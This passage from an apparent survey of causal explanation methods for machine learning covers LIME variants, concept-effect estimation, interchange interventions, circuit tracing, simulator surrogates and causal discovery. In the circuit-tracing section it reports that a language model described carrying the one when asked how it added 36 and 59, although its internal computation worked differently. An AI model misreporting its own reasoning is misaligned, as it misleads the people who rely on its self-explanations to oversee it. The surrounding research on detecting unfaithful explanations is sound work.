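An arrow can appear in nearly every resampled graph and still be wrong, so its stability doesn't measure fidelity. The graph also has no equations for calculating predictions. Sani and colleagues propose checking the arrows by making realistic changes to images, such as adding fluid to an X-ray, but they leave this to future work, along with asking users whether the graphs help them. For now, the method best suits an examiner who wants to know which features might make a difference but doesn't need to know how much.

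### Sampling more realistic neighbours

LIME fits its weighted sum for one prediction by running the system on random variations of a person's record and counting the closest variations most. Many of these variations describe unlikely people. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) gives the example of a 24-year-old who was refused a bank loan. LIME might generate a record of a 24-year-old with a doctorate, and partly as a result identify education as the main cause of the refusal.

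Their variant, CALIME, changes how LIME invents records:

1. It learns a causal graph of the features from existing data.
2. It fits a distribution to each feature that has no cause in the graph, and an equation to each of the others.
3. To invent a record, it changes only features without causes, then recalculates the features that depend on them.
4. It runs the system on these records and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does.

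Education can therefore change only when age does. Cinquini and Guidotti measure fidelity by R², the share of variation in the system's outputs that the weighted sum accounts for.

| Dataset | LIME | CALIME |
|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.657 | 0.661 |
| Red wine | 0.489 | 0.683 |
| Outdoor images | 0.398 | 0.453 |
| Breast cancer | 0.650 | 0.726 |

CALIME did not outperform LIME in every comparison. On the breast cancer data, LIME had higher fidelity (0.44 against 0.41) when the target was a neural network and the explanation could use all 30 features.

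The table also scores each method on different records, namely the ones that method generated and used to fit its weighted sum. CALIME's records generally lie closer together, and a weighted sum is often easier to fit in a small region. A higher R² therefore doesn't show that CALIME is correct on more what-if questions.

The refused borrower shows how realistic records can hide what the software does. If CALIME had found the arrow from salary to balance, it would never change her balance alone. Whenever it changed her salary, it would set her balance to the fitted 0.3S, so the score would be

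S + 5 × 0.3S = 2.5S.

On those records, the bank's own formula fits perfectly, but so does a formula that multiplies salary by 2.5 and ignores balance. The salary-only formula roughly predicts the effect of a raise but wrongly implies that a deposit has no effect. LIME's unrealistic records would distinguish the two formulas because they include cases where balance changes while salary stays the same. An auditor who wants to know how the software works may therefore need such records.

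The borrower would not see the causal graph either. CALIME uses it to choose records but returns only a list of weights, so she would not learn that her savings depend on her salary. The method also takes about ten times as long as LIME and handles only continuous features. Cinquini and Guidotti didn't test it on people, and its most likely user at present is a data scientist who already uses LIME.

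### Estimating the effect of a concept

In text, the things people care about may be spread over several sentences. A restaurant owner might ask how much complaints about service lower the rating that a model assigns to a review. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset for testing answers to such questions. Paid workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change only the opinion of one aspect (food, service, noise or ambiance), which produced 15,089 texts, including the originals.

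The effect of a change on a model f is then

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review).

The researchers trained a version of the language model BERT to rate reviews. Changing a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average and human ratings by 1.84. The same change in the opinion of the service moved BERT's prediction by 1.42 stars but human ratings by only 0.98. A list of such effects can therefore show where a system differs from the judgements it is supposed to imitate.

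An explanation method has to estimate these effects without seeing the edited review. Abraham and colleagues compared established methods with a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the required combination of opinions and compares the model's predictions for the two reviews. Almost every method did worse than the baseline.

Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, improved on these results by training a surrogate on interventions as well as ordinary reviews. The surrogate, or proxy, starts as a copy of the target. It then learns two tasks:

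1. Given a review, give the same output as the target.
2. Given the same review and a marker such as "food becomes negative", give the output that the target gives for the edited review.

Once trained, the proxy predicts the effect of a change without anyone editing the text. For BERT, the average distance between the predicted and actual effects was 0.45, down from 0.74 with the best earlier method. When Wu and colleagues used existing reviews with suitable opinions instead of edited ones, the same kind of proxy had an error of 0.63. The proxy's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the quality of the examples of change.

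The proxies rated reviews about as well as their targets did, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a company could deploy a proxy instead of the original. But Rudin advised using a model that people can read, and a proxy is another neural network of about the same size. It answers what-if questions fairly well but does not show how the variables depend on one another. A restaurant owner could use a list of its answers but could not inspect the proxy to see where it might fail.

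### What counts as changing one concept?

It is hard to edit a concept in a text by hand when other details depend on it. If a job applicant had been a man instead of a woman, her pronouns would be different, and her education and work history might be too. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, build texts for which they know these consequences. They write a structural causal model of the applicants, draw each person's features from it, and have the language model GPT-4o turn the features into a personal statement. To create a counterfactual, they change one feature, recalculate everything that depends on it, and generate the statement again with the same template and background character. They do the same for medical self-reports and for interviews about violence at work.

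The best method tested finds an existing text with the required change, using a network trained on the same task to judge which texts are similar. Its average error was 0.34, where zero is perfect. When two changes had different effects, it put them in the right order about 74% of the time. Asking a language model to write the changed text gave an error of 0.55 and the right order 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. Earlier researchers had found the opposite on the restaurant reviews.

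Toker and colleagues suggest this is because people wrote the edited restaurant reviews, and language models are good at imitating human edits. In the researchers' own texts, the correct counterfactual follows the causal model, which an edit may not. The two tests therefore measure different things. An auditor who wants to know the effect of changing only the pronouns in a statement can make that change and observe the result. The causal model matters if she wants to know how the outcome would have differed had the applicant lived as a man.

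Fidelity also depended on the target model. The best method's error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, a small model trained on the generated texts, and 0.48 for GPT-4o, which was not trained on them. The targets all date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not apply to newer models.

A language model can also explain its own answers, and these explanations take no extra work to extract and are easy to read. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) presents a way to check them. A second language model rewrites a question with one concept changed or removed, and the researchers estimate how far the first model's answers shift. They compare this shift with how often the first model's explanations cite the concept as a reason. If a concept shifts the answers but the explanations rarely mention it, the explanations are misleading. If the concept has consequences elsewhere in the text, the check has the weakness that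 Toker and colleagues found, because it relies on a language model's rewrites.

### Swapping inner states

None of these methods reveals the steps inside a network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Two simple models match it on every input:

- **Left-first:** P := a + b, then output P + c.
- **Right-first:** Q := b + c, then output a + Q.

Both surrogates have perfect fidelity, but they describe different calculations. An interchange intervention, a test that Geiger, Lu and colleagues used in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), can distinguish them. Suppose an engineer thinks that a particular inner state holds a + b.

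1. She runs the network on 1, 2, 3. The output is 6, and the state should hold 3.
2. She runs it on 4, 5, 7. The output is 16, and the state should hold 9.
3. She runs it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replaces the state with the one from the run on 4, 5, 7.
4. She compares the output with the left-first model's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If the state held b + c, the output would be 1 + 12 = 13. An output of 16 would suggest that the state held the whole sum.

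Overwriting an inner value in the bank's program, as in the earlier example, tests the same kind of claim, but here the new value comes from a real run, so the engineer knows the network can produce it. She repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps in which the output matches the prediction is the interchange-intervention accuracy, a version of fidelity for interventions. Pairs with the same a + b can show that her guess is wrong, but a match on them is only weak evidence that it is right, because a state that had no effect on the output would also pass.

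### Finding where a network stores a value

A network rarely stores a value in one convenient place. Suppose it spreads P (the sum a + b) and c over two neurons:

n₁ = P + 2c and n₂ = 2P − c.

The next layer recovers the total as (3n₁ + n₂)/5. The neurons hold 9 and 3 when the inputs are 1, 2, 3, and 23 and 11 when the inputs are 4, 5, 7. Copying only the first neuron's value from the second run into the first gives an output of 14.4, and copying only the second neuron's value gives 7.6. The left-first model predicts 12, so the engineer might reject it even though it is correct.

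The combination (n₁ + 2n₂)/5 equals P. Changing it from 3 to 9 while keeping c fixed sets both neurons to 15, and the output becomes 12. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to search for such combinations automatically. The method rotates the network's inner state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between runs, and adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the simple model's predictions as often as possible.

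In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), some of the same researchers applied a version of the method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They asked the model whether a price lay between two limits. The best match was a short algorithm that checks each limit separately and combines the two answers. Such an algorithm is easy to read, but it covers one narrow task, and the researchers have to think of it before they can test it.

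A rotation can only find values that the network stores in a fairly simple way, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map between inner states and variables.

The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose an inner state still contains enough information to recover a, b and c. A complicated enough map can recover them, calculate whichever intermediate value the simple model requires, and translate a swap of that value into an inner state that produces the predicted output. The map then does the calculation that the simple model attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice with language models with random weights. These models could not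 complete a sentence with the right one of two names, but with a complicated enough map, the interchange-intervention accuracy on this task was still 100%.

A high accuracy therefore means little unless the researcher states what kinds of map she allowed. Limiting the map to rotations prevents the worst cases, but it assumes that networks store information in a form that a rotation can recover, which may not always be true. Running the same search on randomised copies of the network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for such methods, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the map. Even a restricted search can mislead. *Dead Salmons* cites earlier work in which replacing part of an inner state appeared to confirm an explanation because the replacement activated a different pathway from the one the network normally used.

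### Drawing a graph of a language model's steps

Interchange interventions start from a guess about the algorithm. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method in 2025 that doesn't need one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe it in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace parts of the language model with a more readable substitute and then trace how the pieces of the substitute affect one another on a single prompt:

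1. They train a substitute for the layers that do much of the model's processing. Its units, or features, are active only rarely, and many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.
2. They run the prompt and add correction terms wherever the substitute's results differ from the original's. They also fix the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier words to draw on, as it was in the original run.
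3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. They remove weak contributions, group similar features by hand, and draw the rest as an attribution graph.
5. They change some of the features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers prompted a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much like an interchange intervention, except that the method had found the intermediate step by itself.

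Another graph traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total and another computed the last digit. When someone asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was correct, but anyone who relied on that description would wrongly predict the effects of changing the model's internal steps.

Without corrections, the substitute gave the same output as the original in about half of cases. The researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The corrections make the substitute match the original exactly on a given prompt, but that match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the corrections are themselves unexplained and fixing attention leaves out why the model drew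 on some words rather than others.

Researchers using sparse autoencoders, a closely related technique, have found apparently meaningful features even in language models with random weights. A feature that seems to stand for Texas therefore needs the test in step 5 before anyone relies on its label.

Work from 2026 has made the limits clearer. Karimi calls this kind of research exact causal discovery on a network's own computation, but argues that people can't follow billions of small components, so researchers will have to group them into larger variables. *Dead Salmons* cites recent studies of models that reason in inner states instead of written words. Contrary to the explanations researchers had proposed, these studies found that the hidden "thoughts" often didn't cause the models' answers. A graph of such a model could show a sensible series of steps that makes no difference to the output.

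### Training a surrogate for a simulator

Users of a simulator can carry out any intervention and see the whole result, which surveys and medical records don't allow. An agent-based simulator follows many individuals, such as people who can infect one another. It can be slow, so policymakers may want a simpler surrogate that tracks only totals. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2024), train the surrogate to agree with the simulator under the policies that matter.

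An invented epidemic shows what can otherwise go wrong. Suppose each infected person meets ten people a day, three of them at school, and infects each with a probability of 0.05. Early in the epidemic, that gives 0.5 new infections per infected person per day. If 30% of infected people recover each day, a surrogate that tracks only the total number of infections (I) has

daily change in I = (0.5 − 0.3) × I.

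This matches every run in which schools stay open, but it doesn't show what closing them would do. If the surrogate's builder assumes that closing schools halves the infection rate, the daily change becomes (0.25 − 0.3) × I, and the epidemic shrinks. In the simulator, closing schools removes only three of the ten meetings, so the infection rate is 0.35 and the epidemic keeps growing.

Dyer and colleagues' method works as follows:

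1. Choose the interventions of interest, such as lockdowns with different starting dates, and how much weight each should have.
2. Run the simulator under many of them and reduce each run to the totals that the surrogate tracks.
3. Translate each intervention into a change in the surrogate.
4. Adjust the surrogate until its results match the simulator's as closely as possible, on average over the interventions.

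Step 4 minimises

Σ p(i) × KL(simulator's totals under i, surrogate's totals under i),

where p(i) is the weight of intervention i, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This has the same form as the expected error in the test for causal detail. The difference is that the questions now guide the training instead of only judging the finished surrogate.

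In experiments on a simulated epidemic, surrogates trained only on ordinary runs predicted the effects of interventions incorrectly and could have led policymakers to choose worse policies. Surrogates trained on runs with interventions as well matched the simulator closely. In the school example, the rate would fall to 0.35 in runs with schools closed, and the surrogate could use that figure without representing schools or meetings.

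The gain is limited to the interventions in the training set and others like them. A surrogate trained on lockdowns may be wrong about vaccines. Surrogates also inherit the simulator's mistakes, so if the simulator has the wrong number of contacts at school, policymakers who rely on the surrogate will get the wrong advice about closing schools.

### Which shape answers which question?

The shapes differ in what they leave out, so a stakeholder's question can rule most of them out before anyone measures fidelity.

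| Shape | A question it can answer | What it leaves out | Who has tried using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | What would the system return if this entry were different? | How other features would respond | Laypeople, in experiments on rules from trees |
| Feature graph | Does this feature make a difference, or is a hidden one responsible? | The size of the effect | Its developers (Sani and colleagues) |
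| Concept effects | How far would the output move if this aspect of the text changed? | The steps in between | Developers, who compared them with the model's real responses |
| Small algorithm | What would the network return if this intermediate result changed? | Everything outside one task | Developers |
| Attribution graph | Which inner steps led to this output? | Other prompts, and how the model directs its attention | Developers |
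| Simulator surrogate | How would the totals change under this policy? | What happens to individuals | Developers, in simulated policy choices |

A regulator who suspects that the diabetes forest treats men and women unequally could start with a feature graph, then change the entry for gender to measure the size of the effect. A small algorithm would help an engineer repair a neural network, but the regulator has no use for the network's intermediate results. A patient who wants to avoid diabetes can't use any of these surrogates alone, because they all describe the forest's prediction rather than the causes of diabetes.

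There is little evidence about users outside the first row. Madumal and colleagues' experiment with StarCraft players' explanations comes closest to testing a feature graph on ordinary people, but the researchers drew that graph by hand. Nobody has shown that laypeople can read an extracted graph, with its double-headed arrows and circles, or that a doctor would draw the right conclusion from an attribution graph.

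The borrower's question about a raise is also difficult for most of these methods, because the 0.3 that links savings to salary is not in the bank's software. Sani and colleagues' graph could show an arrow from salary to balance, but not the size of the effect. CALIME estimates the size from other people's records, but the borrower doesn't see the estimate.

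## Can machine learning supply the causal relations among the features?

To include the 0.3 that links savings to salary in a surrogate, an analyst needs data about people, an experiment, or someone who already knows the relation. Páez suggests that causal machine learning might help. So far, its methods are useful when someone supplies the causal graph, but they are unreliable at finding the graph from real data.

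### What independence tests can show

Learning a causal graph from data is called causal discovery. One of the oldest methods is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose an analyst has bank records with three columns: salary, balance, and the interest each customer earned last year. In reality, salary affects balance, and both balance and account type affect interest.

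1. The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables.
2. It tests whether each pair is independent. None is, since people with high salaries have larger balances and earn more interest, so all three lines stay.
3. It tests each pair again with the third variable held fixed. Among people with the same balance, salary gives no further information about interest, so the algorithm removes the line between salary and interest.
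4. It tries to turn the remaining lines into arrows.

Step 4 uses two rules, which Buijsman sets out in *Causal Scientific Explanations from Machine Learning*. The first identifies common effects. Suppose the example used inheritance instead of interest, and inheritances were unrelated to salaries. The algorithm would then remove the line between salary and inheritance in step 2, without holding the balance fixed. Both variables would still have a line to the balance, so the rule would point both arrows at the balance.

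The rule works because holding a common effect fixed creates a relation between its causes. Among people with a balance of 25,000, someone who earns 75,000 got 2,500 from other sources, while someone who earns 50,000 got 10,000. Holding a middle step or a common cause fixed removes a relation instead.

| True graph | Are A and C related? | Are they related when B is fixed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
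| A → B → C | Yes | No | A – B – C |
| A ← B ← C | Yes | No | A – B – C |
| A ← B → C | Yes | No | A – B – C |
| A → B ← C | No | Yes | A → B ← C |

The first three graphs give the same test results, and more data would not help. The probability of any combination of values under the first graph is

P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | b).

The first two terms multiply to the probability of a and b together, which also equals P(b) × P(a | b). Substituting this gives the formula for the third graph. Doing the same with b and c then gives

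P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b),

which is the formula for the second graph. Any records that one of these graphs could produce, the others could produce with the same probability. But they disagree about what the borrower should do. If salary affects balance, a raise increases her savings, and if the arrow runs the other way, it doesn't.

Adding a fourth variable can settle which way the arrows point. If the records include both inheritance and interest, the first rule gives arrows from salary and inheritance to balance. The second rule then gives an arrow from balance to interest, because the reverse arrow would make balance a common effect of salary and interest, which the tests ruled out. If the records include only salary and balance, no independence test can determine which way the arrow between them points.

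Other methods work out the direction of more lines by assuming more about the equations, or by searching for the graph that best fits the data. Buijsman warns that the second kind always returns a complete graph, whether or not the data justify one. He describes a neural-network method that found one true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. It also drew one false arrow in 95 of the 100 runs.

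### Assumptions behind the tests

The PC algorithm assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the variables. If some employers pay well and also enrol their staff in savings schemes, salary and balance will be related even if a raise from the same employer would not change anyone's savings. The FCI algorithm, which Sani and colleagues used to explain an image classifier, drops this assumption but leaves more arrows undecided.

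A second assumption is faithfulness, that variables are independent only because of the shape of the graph and never because two effects cancel. Suppose each extra dollar of salary directly adds 30 cents to a borrower's savings balance but also leads her to buy a larger home, whose costs reduce the balance by 30 cents. Salary and balance are then unrelated overall, so the algorithm removes the line between them. By the first rule, it also wrongly makes housing costs a common effect of salary and balance. A borrower who plans to stay in her present home would wrongly conclude from this graph that a raise would add nothing to her savings.

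Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, note that faithfulness is untestable, although exact cancellation is unlikely if the strengths of the effects are unrelated. In a limited sample, however, near-cancellation can mislead a test. Also, no test of whether two variables are independent given a third is valid for every kind of data.

### What experiments and experts add

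An experiment can show which way the arrow points between two features when observation can't. If an employer gave raises to randomly chosen staff and their balances rose, the arrow would run from salary to balance, and no hidden common cause could explain the result. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) proves that, under its model of chain reactions such as a row of falling dominoes, blocking one object at a time is enough to identify the whole causal graph.

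Researchers can test such methods on the light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and sensors whose causal graph is known. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) used ten of its variables. The lights were programmed so that green depends on red and blue depends on green. Each of the three lights also affects all seven sensor readings, so the graph has 23 arrows. The data came from experiments on the lights and did not include which light each experiment had changed. The method recovered all 23 arrows and added four false ones.

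Few people can run such experiments on salaries, but expert knowledge can sometimes replace them. An analyst who knows that employers don't see their staff's bank balances can rule out an arrow from balance to salary. If she is also sure there is no hidden common cause, she can direct the line from salary to balance.

A correct graph also improves explanations. *FADO* (2026) reports a light tunnel test in which a version of SHAP ranked an infrared sensor as the most important influence on another sensor's reading. The infrared sensor does not affect that reading, but the two have a correlation of 0.90 because both respond to the lights. Adjusting for the lights, as the known graph requires, reduced the infrared sensor's importance to almost zero.

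### How well discovery works on real data

Researchers usually test discovery methods on simulated data because they know the true graph. Reisach and colleagues showed that this can make the task far too easy. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise, so variance increases from cause to effect. If A has a variance of 1, and B is 1.5A plus noise with a variance of 1, then B has a variance of 1.5² + 1 = 3.25.

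They therefore tried a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it. On simulated data, it did as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, the algorithms could no longer recover the graphs. In the simulations, variance increased from cause to effect along more than 94% of causal paths on average. In a real protein dataset, the figure was 57%, compared with 50% by chance.

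Sorting would probably get the loan example backwards. When people save 30% of their salaries, balances vary less than salaries unless other influences on savings vary almost as much as salaries do. So sorting would put balances before salaries, as their cause. If the bank recorded balances but not salaries in cents, the order would reverse.

Newer methods train a neural network on many simulated causal models and then apply it to new data. *FoundCause* (2026) presents one that allows for hidden common causes. *CDFM* (2026) presents another and claims, based on light-tunnel data, that what the network learned from simulations transfers to real physical systems.

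*CausalArena* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared 18 methods, including both of these, on 1,200 simulated causal models and 13 real datasets with published graphs. The table gives average F1 scores for finding arrows from observational data alone. It covers the best method on the simulated models and the two best on the real data.

| Method | Randomly generated models | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.21 |
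| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.39 |

If a method scores 0.39 and makes as many false alarms as misses, about six in ten of the arrows it draws are wrong, and it fails to find about six in ten of the true ones. On the seven real datasets that included interventions, the best score was 0.46. These scores are averages, and results differed widely between datasets. Some of the published graphs may also be wrong.

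The PC algorithm scored 0.31 on the randomly generated models, only slightly better than the 0.28 of a control that put the variables in random order. But it made about half as many total errors as the control, which drew far too many arrows. Collecting more records of the same kind seems to help little, because most methods barely improved beyond 1,000 or 2,000 records.

F1 gives every arrow equal weight, even though some matter more to the borrower than others. A false arrow between two features she can't change may do her no harm, but a missing arrow from salary to balance would add 15,000 to the raise she thinks she needs. The scores therefore don't measure how often a surrogate built on these graphs would lead to bad advice. They do show that an analyst should check the arrows users will rely on before putting a discovered graph into a surrogate.

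### When the variables are missing too

Bank records come with ready-made variables such as salary, but an X-ray contains only pixels. Causal representation learning tries to learn the variables from data like this, along with the causal relations between them. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three such methods on the light tunnel. The methods had to recover the brightness of three coloured lights and the angles of two polarising filters from the images and sensor readings that these settings produced.

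None of the methods did so consistently. The variables that one method learned from 60,000 photographs had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the true settings, and its five runs produced very different graphs. On artificial images of the same tunnel, without the random noise of a real camera, the correlation was 0.89. An ordinary network trained with the correct settings could predict them from the photographs, so the photographs did contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues point out that although success in such a simple system would have guaranteed little, failure is a bad sign for more complicated ones.

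Simulated images have given better results. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovered the exact graph of four hidden variables from 10,000 simulated images of balls, although the researchers specified in advance that there were four variables with two values each. For *CausalVerse* (2025), Chen, Deng and colleagues built 24 simulated scenes that were more realistic, because they knew of no real image collection with a known causal structure. They found that existing methods still have difficulty, particularly with complex scenes.

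Text raises the same problem, but the methods that estimate the effects of concepts in restaurant reviews and job applications avoid it because people choose the concepts beforehand. That may be the better approach for surrogates in general, since a doctor can't use a learned variable until somebody has worked out what it stands for.

### Graphs drafted by language models

A language model can propose arrows from the variables' names alone, using what people have written about them. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) measured how accurate these proposals are. On a small network about lung disease, one Qwen3 model had an F1 score of 0.56 when given only the variables' names, and 0.84 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. On munin1, a much larger medical network, it found a quarter to a half of the true arrows, depending on the prompt, but only 1% to 3% of the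 arrows it proposed were correct.

Scores on well-known networks may also reflect memorization. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) used a standard lung-disease network but left out its name and renamed its variables, to discourage the models from reproducing the published graph. For each pair of variables, it asked the models for the probability that a link exists and the probability that it runs in a given direction. Separating these is sensible because data can often show that two variables are linked without showing the direction.

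Language models do better when a text already describes the causes. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4 extracted graphs from clean written examples with an F1 score above 0.85, while a smaller model, LLaMA, did much worse when the examples contained distractions or gaps. This test measures reading comprehension rather than knowledge of the world. Newer models may do better on both tasks.

For the borrower, a language model would very likely propose the arrow from salary to balance, because it is common knowledge that people save out of their income. A language model is less useful for the nail infection in the diabetes tree, where the question is whether a surprising correlation is causal.

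### Recourse with partial knowledge

A borrower may not need the exact equations. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* assumes that the causal graph is known and there are no hidden common causes, but that the equations are unknown. It first shows that if other features depend on the ones a person changes, only the true equations can, in general, guarantee that her action will work, however much data anyone collects.

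Even randomised experiments can't remove this limit, as a simpler version of the paper's example shows. Suppose half of all people save enough for a loan without a raise, and half of a randomly chosen group save enough with one. The raise might change nothing for anybody, or it might reverse everyone's behaviour, so that savers start spending and spenders start saving. Both explanations fit the experiment, but a raise would help someone who doesn't save enough now only if the second is true. The deposit of 5,000 avoids this problem because no other feature in the loan example depends on the balance.

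The paper therefore aims for actions that will probably work. One of its methods considers many possible equations and gives more weight to those that fit the data. For each action, this produces a range of possible results instead of a single one. The method then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

average of h ≥ 0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of h),

where h is the chance of approval according to the bank's model, and the average runs over the possible results. A larger γ makes the advice more cautious.

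The same idea can be worked out by hand for the refused borrower. If she saves a share k of any extra salary, a raise of r brings her score to

200,000 + r(1 + 5k).

Suppose an analyst estimates the savings rate k at 0.3, with a standard error of 0.05 and a normal distribution. A raise of 10,000 works only if k is at least 0.3, so it has a 50% chance of success. A raise of 12,500 works if k is at least 0.2, so its chance is about 98%. Not knowing the exact savings rate adds 2,500 to the raise she has to plan for, whereas ignoring savings would add 15,000.

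A second method assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates how an action affects people who match the individual on the features that the action leaves unchanged, and looks for an action that works for them on average. The researchers compared both methods with single best estimates of the equations on simulated loan applicants with seven features, including age, income and savings. The table shows results when a logistic regression made the decisions. Effort is the size of the recommended change relative to the range of each feature.

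| Source of the advice | Actions that worked | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8% |
| Best linear estimate | 19% | 15.4% |
| Best flexible estimate | 41% | 15.6% |
| Many possible equations | 100% | 18.0% |
| Effects on similar people | 94% | 23.7% |

Slightly more effort from the applicant made the advice much more likely to work. Advice based on a single estimate is meant to get the applicant just past the approval threshold, so a small error in the wrong direction leads to a refusal. But the gain depends on the bank's model. With a random forest, advice based on single estimates already worked 92% to 94% of the time.

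This is the closest existing result to a model that is causal enough without being complete. A borrower can choose an acceptable chance of failure, and the method calculates how much extra effort that requires. But the probabilities are reliable only if the assumptions hold, and the applicants were simulated, so nobody knows how often such advice would work for real borrowers. Someone also has to supply the graph, and the scores in CausalArena suggest that it should usually be people who know the subject. If they know only part of the graph, the paper suggests recommending only actions whose effects can be determined from that part.

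### Equations taken from a predictive model

An analyst might instead extract the equations from a network that already predicts well. Buijsman, who examines this idea for science, thinks methods such as interchange interventions can produce a small set of equations with recognisable variables, which scientists could treat as a candidate explanation of the world. He expects many of these candidates to be wrong even when they match the network.

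Hidden causes are one reason machine learning may not supply the causal relations among the features. Equations extracted from the network that predicted deaths from pneumonia would probably show asthma as protective, because the network's inputs left out the level of care. Equations that matched the network more closely would also reproduce this error more closely. Adding the level of care to the inputs might help, but a network can predict well without representing how its inputs affect one another.

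Predictive models can also break physical laws. Buijsman cites a climate model that violates the conservation of energy, especially in conditions unlike its training data. Equations extracted from it would do the same, so a scientist using them to study a much warmer planet would be relying on them where they are least reliable. Buijsman concludes that extracted equations are a starting point for experiments.

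### When the causal model is opaque too

Once somebody has supplied a graph, machine learning can estimate the size of an effect. Suppose older people earn more and also have larger balances for other reasons, such as having saved for longer. A simple comparison would then credit salary with some of the effect of age. A method called double machine learning corrects for this:

1. Train one model to predict salary from age, and keep the part of each salary that it fails to predict.
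2. Train another to predict balance from age, and keep the unpredicted part of each balance.
3. Estimate how the leftover balances change with the leftover salaries.

If age is the only common cause and the models are good, the answer should be close to 0.3. Buijsman describes a study of oil spills that used the same method and found that chemical dispersants slowed the breakdown of oil in water with little salt but sped it up in saltier water. An average effect would have hidden this difference, and the average savings rate might similarly mislead a borrower with unusual habits.

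Causal forests estimate how an effect varies from person to person. Rehill and Biddle explain in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning* (2023) that the usual version first makes the same kind of correction as double machine learning. It then grows many decision trees and treats two people as similar if they often end up in the same leaf. A person's estimated effect is a weighted average over the people most similar to her. Nobody can follow thousands of trees, so a forest used to supply causal knowledge is itself an opaque system.

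Rehill and Biddle tried to explain a causal forest that estimated the effects of raising the school leaving age in Australia. They found that tools designed for predictive models suited it poorly, and that replacing the forest with a model simple enough to read increased the error unacceptably. This was a single application, and a simple model might do better elsewhere. Neural networks that produce causal graphs are also hard to inspect. An analyst who doubts an arrow from the PC algorithm can look up the tests behind it, but FoundCause, which is one of these networks, has no such list of tests.

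An analyst could extract a small tree from a causal forest, much as Bastani and colleagues did with the diabetes forest, and measure how often the two agree. But the causal forest's estimates are harder to check than a prediction of diabetes, which can later be confirmed or refuted, because nobody can observe the same borrower both with and without a raise. A borrower who follows such a tree relies on the tree matching the forest and on the forest being accurate for people like her, and she can't test either by querying the bank.
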